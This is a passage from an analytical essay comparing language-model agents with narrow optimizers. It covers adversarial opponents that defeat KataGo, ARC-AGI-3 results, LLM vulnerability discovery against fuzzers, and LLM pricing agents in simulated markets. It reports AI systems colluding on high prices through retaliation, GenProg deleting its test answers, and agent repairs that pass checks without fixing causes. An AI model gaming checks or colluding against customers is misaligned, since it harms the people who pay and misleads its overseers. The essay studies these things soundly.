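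The first such opponent got KataGo to pass early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained another opponent, which instead got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This opponent lost to human amateurs, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

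KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search reduced its losses slowly. The opponent still won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo ran one million simulations per move, and 72 percent when it ran ten million, which can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The selection formula may explain why. Q is an average of the network's evaluations, so if the network misevaluates nearly every position in which the ring has not yet been captured, extra simulations mostly repeat the error. Only the lines that reach the capture correct it, and those lines are a small part of the tree when the prior does not favor them, because the search goes deep on moves the network already rates highly.

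One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from game records and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of games. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine free stones, a very large head start. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The researchers had found the weakness with another narrow optimizer, which used ordinary Go moves and no knowledge from outside the game.

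Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tried to repair the fault. KataGo's developers had already added examples of the ring attack to its training, and the repaired program never lost to the original attacker. After further training, that attacker won 92 percent of games with a slight variation on the same trick. Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender also failed to remove the fault. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defender, beat the final defender in 81 percent of games at 512 simulations per move. The fault also remained after a change in the type of neural network, so the researchers suspect that self-play causes it. A program that always faces a copy of itself has little chance to learn about mistakes that both players share.

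Amateurs easily learn to handle such rings, and the variations give them little trouble. This is the best evidence from these games that human and machine knowledge differ, since a person learns an idea that applies to all rings while the programs seem to learn about rings of particular shapes. It does not yet show a difference in kind, because the attackers' success fell as KataGo searched more, and unlimited search would eventually find every capture. In practice, though, that defense would require too much computation.

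### Prior and search in one formula

In the selection formula, knowledge and search can substitute for each other. With a better prior, the program needs fewer simulations before it tries a move, and more simulations can make up for a worse prior. AlphaGo's self-play policy network, without any search, won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. AlphaZero's training uses search to improve the prior, so the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that its earlier searches needed many simulations to find.

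This favors the view that language-model agents and narrow optimizers lie on a continuum. A program with equal priors and an enormous search is at one end, a program with excellent priors and no search is at the other, and the same formula covers the whole range. A language model can supply the priors, as it does when researchers combine language models with search in mathematics. The agent's knowledge of the world would then affect how soon it tries a plan, but would not give it a second way of finding plans.

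However, the continuum holds only under certain conditions. AlphaGo could try a move a million times because it had an exact copy of the game, where failure used up only computing time. It also had an unambiguous result at the end of each game and a complete list of moves to assign priors to. That list did not include actions outside the game, such as phoning Lee in the middle of the night, so they had no prior at all, and more search would not have given them one.

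For the same reason, DeepMind did not have to predict Move 37 to know that it could do no more than put one stone on an empty point. A system can be inventive while its operators know every action it can take, so inventiveness alone does not make a system hard to contain. The argument for a difference in kind requires an agent with an open-ended set of actions, or one that can apply what it knows to a task it has never practiced. AlphaZero could not do the latter even between board games. The same design learned Go, chess and shogi, but, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well.

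## Unfamiliar video games, with and without prior knowledge

A person playing an unfamiliar video game usually makes progress within minutes, without the enormous amount of practice that AlphaZero needed for each board game. This could be because people already know many things that apply to the game, such as that keys open doors, or because they learn more from each attempt.

The argument from broad knowledge does not distinguish between having knowledge and learning quickly. The human who imagines the honeycomb dam, for instance, must first learn two trades and then combine them. The two abilities raise different worries for a deployer. Knowledge gives an agent an advantage in surroundings like those its training text describes, while fast learning would help it anywhere, including in a company's private software that nobody has written about.

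### What familiar cues are worth

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured the value of prior knowledge by hiding the cues that let people use it. In their game, the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They made versions with the same structure and shortest route but different pictures or controls. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and no one played more than one. They told the players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but did not tell them the goal.

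| What the researchers changed | Average minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replaced objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background textures made platforms and ladders hard to pick out | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures misled, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
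| Background textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Decoy blocks covered the platforms and hid the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues above disappeared at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

The most general knowledge helped players most. They took longer when they could not tell which things were objects than when they could see the objects but not identify them. Specific knowledge also helped. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks.

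In the last version, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could solve the game only by memorizing it. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty, because the players who quit were probably doing badly.

The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program, but on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for such programs. The program began with no knowledge of keys or ladders. It got a reward only at the end of the game, but also had a built-in incentive to explore. It needed about 4 million inputs with ordinary pictures and about as many with unfamiliar textures. Forty people finished the first version in about 3,000 inputs, and another forty finished the second in about 6,500. The program therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did with ordinary pictures,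 and about 600 times as many with unfamiliar textures.

Some of that remaining advantage must come from other knowledge, such as that objects fall and that the left key moves a figure left, and some may come from a better way of learning. The experiment cannot show how much each contributes, because the researchers have no result for the program on the large game where people lost all their visual cues.

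Even the program had one prior. It took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of neural network, which is designed to treat similar patterns similarly.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, thirty people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

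### Measuring learning separately from knowledge

The AI researcher François Chollet built a definition of intelligence around this distinction. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. A developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or practice, so skill alone is weak evidence of this ability. By this standard, AlphaZero's chess is less impressive than its results suggest, because it needed so much practice.

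The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a set of video games called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test for this kind of efficiency. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells, where a player can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They kept what psychologists call core knowledge: objects hold together and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. They also required that a million steps of random play not beat any level after the easy first one.

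The games leave out keys and doors but keep the idea of an object, which helped Dubey's players more than any other cue. People therefore still bring useful knowledge to the games.

Each level's score depends on how many actions the player takes when first playing it. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A model that took ten times as many actions as the human would score 1 percent, but the testers stop it at five times as many. Later levels count more toward the total score.

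The foundation's statement that humans can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished all its levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's score on the public games at 48 percent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that tests in this family may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

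### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

At release, the best of four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The paper explained such failures by arguing that AI models reason well only in fields their training covers, while "human reasoning capability is not bound by domain knowledge". This comes close to claiming that humans and models differ in kind, in humans' favor.

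The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and 30.16 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup. For November, ARC Prize lists 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, without naming the setup. It also lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

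The two setups differ in what the model remembers. OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The foundation replied that a fair comparison requires one standardized approach without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

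By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from two setups. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score with the adapter was 99.9 percent. The legal moves were the same in both setups, so better memory alone let the same model find more solutions.

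Part of the sudden rise comes from the scoring rule. An agent that finished every level in three times the human number of actions would score only 11 percent, so a threefold gain in efficiency would raise its score to 100. But ARC Prize also reports that once a leading model "understands" a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even on games they could solve. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This looks more like a threshold than steady improvement, at least within a single game.

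It is harder to tell whether the models did this by learning during the game or by using what they already knew. The score counts only actions inside the game, while Chollet's definition also accounts for what the system learned beforehand. The foundation suspects that practice on similar puzzles inflated scores on its two earlier tests. On one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard number code for colors, which the prompt did not mention. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation scores models on private games that it deliberately made different from the public ones. That makes memorized solutions unlikely, but a developer could still have trained a model on many invented games of the same general type.

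The models' methods also make it hard to separate prior knowledge from learning. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were and which actions to take in what order. When testers let it run code, it wrote separate programs for one maze game to find routes, handle combat, model moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, similarly had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against past observations, and use it to plan. The training text could not have contained the rules of a new game, but it contains many programs and many examples of people testing hypotheses, and a model that has learned from these knows a good deal about how to work out rules.

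This supports the argument for unforeseen means, because an agent that knows how to investigate a system does not need to have read about it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the model builds symbolic models of the games but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. The games are also small, with a handful of controls, so they test how quickly an agent learns the permitted means but do not show how it would fare in a rich domain.

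*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the contest for specially built systems with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that runs offline. The contest uses a different set of private games, so this score is not directly comparable with the leading models' scores, but the result makes it hard to argue that only the largest general models can learn such games.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

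Astra's notes are evidence that it had a model of each game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any sufficiently capable agent must, under certain conditions, have learned such a model, whether or not it writes anything down.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe fully. The agent has at least two actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

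For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time.

The proof recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. Offer the agent a choice of two goals, one that requires the door to open on at most three of ten pulls and one that requires it to open on more than three. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. Repeating the offer with other numbers shows where its choice switches, and the switching point gives an estimate of how often the lever works. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is at most

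√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an outcome with a 50% chance and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the maximum error in the agent's model is about 0.25 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 1,000 must have about as accurate a model as one with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 100.

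This supports a graded view, because the required accuracy rises smoothly as the agent masters longer goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is optimal only for goals it must meet with its very next action need not have learned the probabilities at all. That looks like a break, but the requirement increases gradually from there. At depth 2, for an outcome with an even chance, the formula allows an error of at least 0.71, which is more than any estimate could be wrong by, so it still requires nothing. A smooth rise in accuracy can still have abrupt effects when a plan has many steps.

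The researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved with depth much as the formula would predict.

The theorem does not separate language-model agents from narrow optimizers. It applies to any agent that meets its conditions, including a narrow program that handles long goals in one small environment. It concerns many goals in one environment, not knowledge of many fields. It also shows only that the agent's behavior contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

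The theorem also leaves a gap for rare events. With a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 100, it permits an error of about 1.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 1 percent, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. This gap is important for unforeseen means because a plan that nobody prepared for may well depend on a rare transition, and general competence does not guarantee that the agent knows about it.

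Richens and colleagues also conclude that if nobody can learn an accurate model of a domain in advance, no agent can guarantee good performance on goals that take many steps without learning as it acts, and that how fast it can interact with the domain then limits how fast it learns.

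## Random testing and language models in the search for software bugs

A language-model agent often outdoes a narrow optimizer partly because it can take more actions. It mostly lacks that advantage when searching for software bugs. A video player, for example, has to accept any string of bytes as a possible video file, and a program with no information about video can supply such a string as easily as a language model can. If the model finds flaws that the other program misses, a wider choice of inputs does not explain the difference.

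The narrow optimizer here is a fuzzer. It starts with sample inputs, called seeds, and makes altered copies of them, for instance by changing a few bytes or joining parts of two inputs. It runs the software on each copy and records which parts of the code run. If a copy reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a seed. If a copy crashes the software, the fuzzer reports a bug. Thompson's algorithm searched for circuits in much the same way, using a measured voltage as its score. Like that algorithm, a fuzzer needs no information about what its target is for.

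### What fuzzing finds and where it stalls

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source software. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service was processing ten trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs. By May 2025, it had found more than 13,000 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and 50,000 bugs, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*. Blind search therefore finds many faults that programmers did not foresee.

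Like the evolutionary searches, fuzzing stalls when partial success is not rewarded, in this case when a partly correct input reaches no new code. If a program continues only when eight bytes all have particular values, and it compares all eight at once, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations to search. Trying them all would take some 5,000 years at ten trillion tries a day. Engineers can get around this obstacle by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of values that the program checks for, but they have to know which values to include.

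The amount of new code a fuzzer reaches is also an imperfect score. A line that divides by a number fails only when that number is zero, so a fuzzer can run the line many times, record it as covered and miss the bug. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2024), Google likewise warns that covering every line of a function does not show that the function is free of bugs.

### A new flaw in SQLite

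In October 2024 Big Sleep, an agent from Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero, found a memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The developers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and the programmers' descriptions of them, and asked it to look for related mistakes that might remain. The agent read the surrounding code, formed a rather vague suspicion and wrote a database query to test it (Google Project Zero, 2024). The first test failed because it needed a component missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a substitute and eventually crashed the program, but the bug was slightly different from the one it had suspected. The crash occurred because a function that expected ordinary column numbers did not handle a special value that the rest of SQLite sometimes uses instead.

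SQLite's developers fixed this flaw on the day they received the report, so the flaw never appeared in an official release. A fuzzer usually works through a harness, a short program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to some part of the software. Existing fuzzers had missed the flaw because no input could reach it through their harnesses. The harness that OSS-Fuzz used left out the component with the flaw, and another harness contained an older, unaffected version of the function.

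Project Zero then removed this handicap by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program it had given the agent, after checking that the seeds contained the necessary keywords. AFL found nothing in 150 hours of processor time, and adding the keywords to its dictionary did not help. The team concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if it started from a seed very close to the crashing query.

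That is a small test, and AFL is poorly suited to database queries because the database software rejects most altered text as ungrammatical. In 2024, the team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

### Planted flaws in a DARPA contest

A much larger comparison came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older tools and ran without human help for about 143 hours. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, most of them made by hand so that the models could not have memorized them. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43.

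Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later tested an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws. They gave it 16 processor cores for each harness and up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded.

| | Flaws in C programs | Flaws in Java programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by the ordinary fuzzer | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the teams' systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
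| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The teams had far larger computing budgets than this test, which may account for some of the 22. Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models, because nearly all the teams' systems already included the same basic fuzzing. One team, Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to this fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer had missed.

The kinds of flaw also suggest that the models were responsible for finding them. Some lay behind complicated file formats such as PDF, and others behind compression or text patterns, where a nearly correct input gives a fuzzer no useful feedback. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that supplied a recent code change. A model can read the change and write an input aimed at it, but an ordinary fuzzer does not use that information.

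Some systems missed flaws that the fuzzer found easily. One cause was a very large program that filled the machine's disk. Another was a bug that appears only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded it. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these misses to engineering faults, and estimate that a system that reliably applied only the standard techniques would have finished in the top three. DARPA's total of 54 implies that the teams together missed only two of the 34 flaws the fuzzer found.

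Two of the flaws that nobody found required the system to carry out encryption and similar calculations, which the models kept getting wrong. Several others were in a PDF program, where one easily triggered fault kept stopping the tests before they reached the deeper flaws.

### Flaws that survived for decades

The planted flaws were new, so they do not show whether a model can find flaws that years of testing have missed. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found several such flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use.

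FFmpeg is the better comparison because it is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. Anthropic says automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The code reserves one number as a marker for "empty" and assumes that a certain count will never get that high. The count stays far below that number in real videos, and raising it a little reaches no new code, so a fuzzer would get no sign that it was closer to the bug. Someone who reads the code can notice that nothing enforces the assumption.

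The researchers gave the model the source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the software to check, adding its own diagnostic code when necessary. To save effort, they first had it rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then started with the highest-rated files.

Carlini and colleagues say the FFmpeg case points to a "qualitative difference" between language models and earlier methods. But the model also needed many attempts. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

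Language models also differed widely in performance. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, and grades the resulting crashes in five tiers of severity. Claude Opus 4.6 reached no higher than the third tier, and did so only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, complete control of the program, on ten targets. Both models could read code and run tests, so those abilities alone do not explain the difference.

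### Models that help fuzzers

Language models can also help fuzzers reach more code. Google began using them to write harnesses in 2023, and one of these led a fuzzer to a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The flaw was probably two decades old, and Google said that no existing harness written by people could have exposed it. SC Media reports that this method found 26 bugs and covered more than 370,000 lines of code that fuzzers had not reached before. The model wrote the harnesses, and the fuzzer found the bugs by blind search. FuzzingBrain describes a 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw that was found after a broken harness was repaired, which may not have required a language model at all.

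In the DARPA contest, language models wrote short programs that generated inputs, and fuzzers used these inputs as seeds. An input that didn't crash the software could still be close enough for a few random changes to cause a crash. The fuzzers in turn reported which code they had reached, so the models could work on the remaining obstacles.

### Whether the model is only a better prior

A good prior only let AlphaGo's search try certain moves sooner, and a longer search would have tried them anyway. Similarly, a language model might be just a fuzzer with a better prior over inputs.

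The SQLite case partly supports this. Big Sleep's query is 54 characters long, and a keyboard can produce about 10^107 strings of that length. Many of them would expose the same flaw, but a program typing at random would almost certainly never produce one. A system that writes only meaningful queries has far fewer strings to try. The file ratings in Anthropic's tests are a prior, since the model assigns them before testing anything.

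However, the keywords that Project Zero gave AFL also improved its prior, and AFL still failed because it had nothing to guide how it combined them. A language model can get that guidance from the code. It has learned from its training text what mistakes programmers tend to make, so it can infer what a function's programmer assumed and write an input that violates the assumption.

AlphaGo's prior depends on the position in front of it, just as a language model's prior depends on the code, so someone who favors the simpler reading can answer that the language model's prior is nothing new. But the two priors differ mainly in where they come from. AlphaGo's policy network learned from the game it was going to play, while a language model learns from other programs and from what people have written about them, which gives it a good start even on code that nobody has tested.

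One result from the contest fits the simpler reading poorly. The program shadowsocks contained the same mistake in five places in one large function. Three systems repaired instances for which they had no crashing input, because some of them recognized the pattern and fixed every instance together. GenProg, the evolutionary repair program that once deleted its own test answers, scores each repair by running tests, so it would have had no failing test to guide it to those instances.

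Recognition of this kind is still unreliable. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, a general coding agent, repair the planted flaws using a model from early 2025. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic check were wrong, often because they prevented the crash without removing its cause.

Language-model agents do not differ in kind from fuzzers at finding crashes under the strict definition, since a fuzzer with unlimited time and a suitable harness would eventually try every input. Knowledge still accounts for most of the practical difference, because fuzzers had 16 years to try the inputs they missed in FFmpeg.

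### A flaw that people had already suspected

On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaws back more than a decade. Broadly, an error at the wrong moment could leave PHP's internal records in a bad state, and PHP would later treat them as sound.

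In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues used fuzzing to support their reading of the code. Fuzzing had not exposed the more serious flaw, but the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a PHP developer saw the first signs of it while fixing one of the audit's findings. The security team thought an attack might be possible in theory but found no concrete way to carry one out. Every repair it considered had drawbacks, and the work stalled repeatedly over months.

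In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that the flaw could give an attacker control of a server. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day, and the security company Wiz followed within two weeks. Tzadik and colleagues at Wiz say that proving the danger required a chain of steps near the limit of what human researchers could manage, as well as repeated testing and adjustment for each target. With language models, they could adapt a working demonstration to several applications within hours.

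Model-assisted searches also produce many false leads. Since July, the PHP team has published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

The PHP Foundation blames the delay on slow decision-making, a shortage of staff, and the lack of any known way to take over a server through the flaw. The developers had foreseen the hazard, but it seemed less urgent than it was because it looked hard to exploit. They based that judgment on what people could find in 2024, and it was no longer safe once models could help people find more.

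## Pricing programs given the same choices

A language model searching for bugs can read the source code, while an ordinary fuzzer gets feedback only on which parts of the code ran. Pricing experiments allow a closer comparison because economists have put narrow optimizers and language models in the same simulated markets, where their only action is to set a price. These sellers can't phone a rival or mislead a customer, so if broad knowledge gives language models a way to profit that narrow programs lack, that way must be a sequence of prices.

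At least one such sequence lets two competing sellers both earn more than competition normally allows. Each can do so by keeping its price high and responding to any cut by the other with a cut of its own.

### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

Many of these experiments use the market studied by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products over many periods. In each period both name a price at the same moment, and customers then buy from one of them or from neither. Each unit costs 1 to make. If A charges *p* and B charges *r*, A sells

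100 × e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) / (e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *r*)/0.25) + 1)

The final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing, and a number smaller than 0.25 would make customers switch more readily to the cheaper product. The formula gives these profits per period:

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
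| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

If the sellers met only once, A would gain 7.2 by undercutting, so the high price would not hold. When they meet repeatedly, B can respond to the cut by charging 1.47 in the next period. A's best reply is then to charge 1.47 too, which earns it 22.3 instead of 33.8, a loss of 11.5 that exceeds the gain from undercutting. A seller that expects this punishment, and cares about the next period almost as much as this one, will therefore keep its price high.

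Economists usually use the word "collusion" only for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments of this kind. The sellers don't have to communicate, which is a problem for competition law because it mostly targets explicit agreements.

### Q-learning finds the threat by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues had programs set both firms' prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, meaning the prices both firms charged recently, and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total profit from charging that price now and the best prices afterwards. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate for the current situation and occasionally picks one at random.

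Suppose the program charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit π and arrives in situation *s′*. It then changes one cell:

new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in *s′*)

The learning rate α sets how far each result moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, makes later profit count for less.

For example, let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.95, and suppose the rival punishes any cut with one period at 1.47 before returning to 1.92. Holding the monopoly price forever is worth 33.75/0.05, or 675, and undercutting once is worth slightly less, about 671.4. If the table's estimate for undercutting is mistakenly 680, one try lowers it only to 679.1, and it takes nine tries to fall below the value of holding. With 21 possible prices and a memory of one period, the table has 9,261 cells, and the program updates only one each period. The correct values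 also keep changing because the rival is learning at the same time.

No general proof guarantees that several Q-learners in one market will settle on anything. In the simulations they did, usually on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the old price. The effect was weaker but still substantial with three or four firms. The programs had no knowledge of the market and no instruction to cooperate, and they needed hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning.

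High prices could also come from a failure to learn. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove that Q-learners starting from a table of zeros have a positive probability of locking in a high price merely because they never tried to undercut it. The same process can lock in the competitive price.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test that separates the two explanations. They copy a running market, force one seller to cut its price for a single period, and compare the rival's next price with its price in the unaltered original. For each unit of the forced cut, a rival maximizing only current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 units. The Q-learners in their pricing runs lowered theirs by 1.3 units, and the seller that had undercut them lost money. A program with no concept of competitors, which treats a rival's price like any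 other input, can therefore learn to punish a rival for undercutting.

### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the model received its production cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and the prices and its own results from up to 100 earlier periods. It also received two short files of plans and insights that it had written the period before. The instructions, written in everyday language, were to maximize the user's long-run profit. They included no demand formula and did not mention collusion, retaliation, or that the competitor was a computer program. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

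Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other invited riskier experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the version that stressed profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits near the monopoly maximum.

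When the researchers asked models with either set of instructions whether a lower price would usually sell more, all 20 answers in each group were yes. Both groups had this knowledge, so the difference arose because the wording affected which knowledge the models acted on.

Such effects are hard to predict. The researchers later told the model to prefer early profit to late profit, which should weaken the threat of future punishment. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. But the model mentioned price wars in its plans 1.7 times as often as it did under otherwise similar instructions, perhaps because even a request to discount the future drew its attention to the future.

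In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profitability. The average price was 1.79, still above the competitive level, and the average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit. GPT-4, a much less capable model, had come close to the monopoly profit with the same instructions.

The method also carried over to a different task. In a repeated auction where two bidders value an item equally and the higher bid wins, the competitive result is for both to bid the full value. When GPT-4 agents were reminded that lower bids mean higher profits, they often bid well below the full value and kept an average of 11.5 percent of it as profit. When they were reminded that higher bids win more often, they kept 0.6 percent. Q-learners can also learn to bid low in such auctions, but they have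 to start again from an empty table.

### Changing what the model wrote about price wars

The models sometimes warned in their plans against starting a price war, and they did so more often with the wording that produced higher prices. To find out whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an early period, erased the model's insights, and replaced its plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. They then compared the model's next price with the one it had originally charged.

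Across 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Erasing the insights might have contributed to the rise, but when the researchers ran the same procedure with sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038 across 4,032 trials. The model's written plans therefore influence its prices in the expected direction. However, the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. Concern about price wars partly explains the high prices, but it is probably not the main reason.

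Fish and colleagues also found that a model's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the models punished price cuts. This is weaker evidence, because prices can move together without punishment. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model they had told to consider only the current period.

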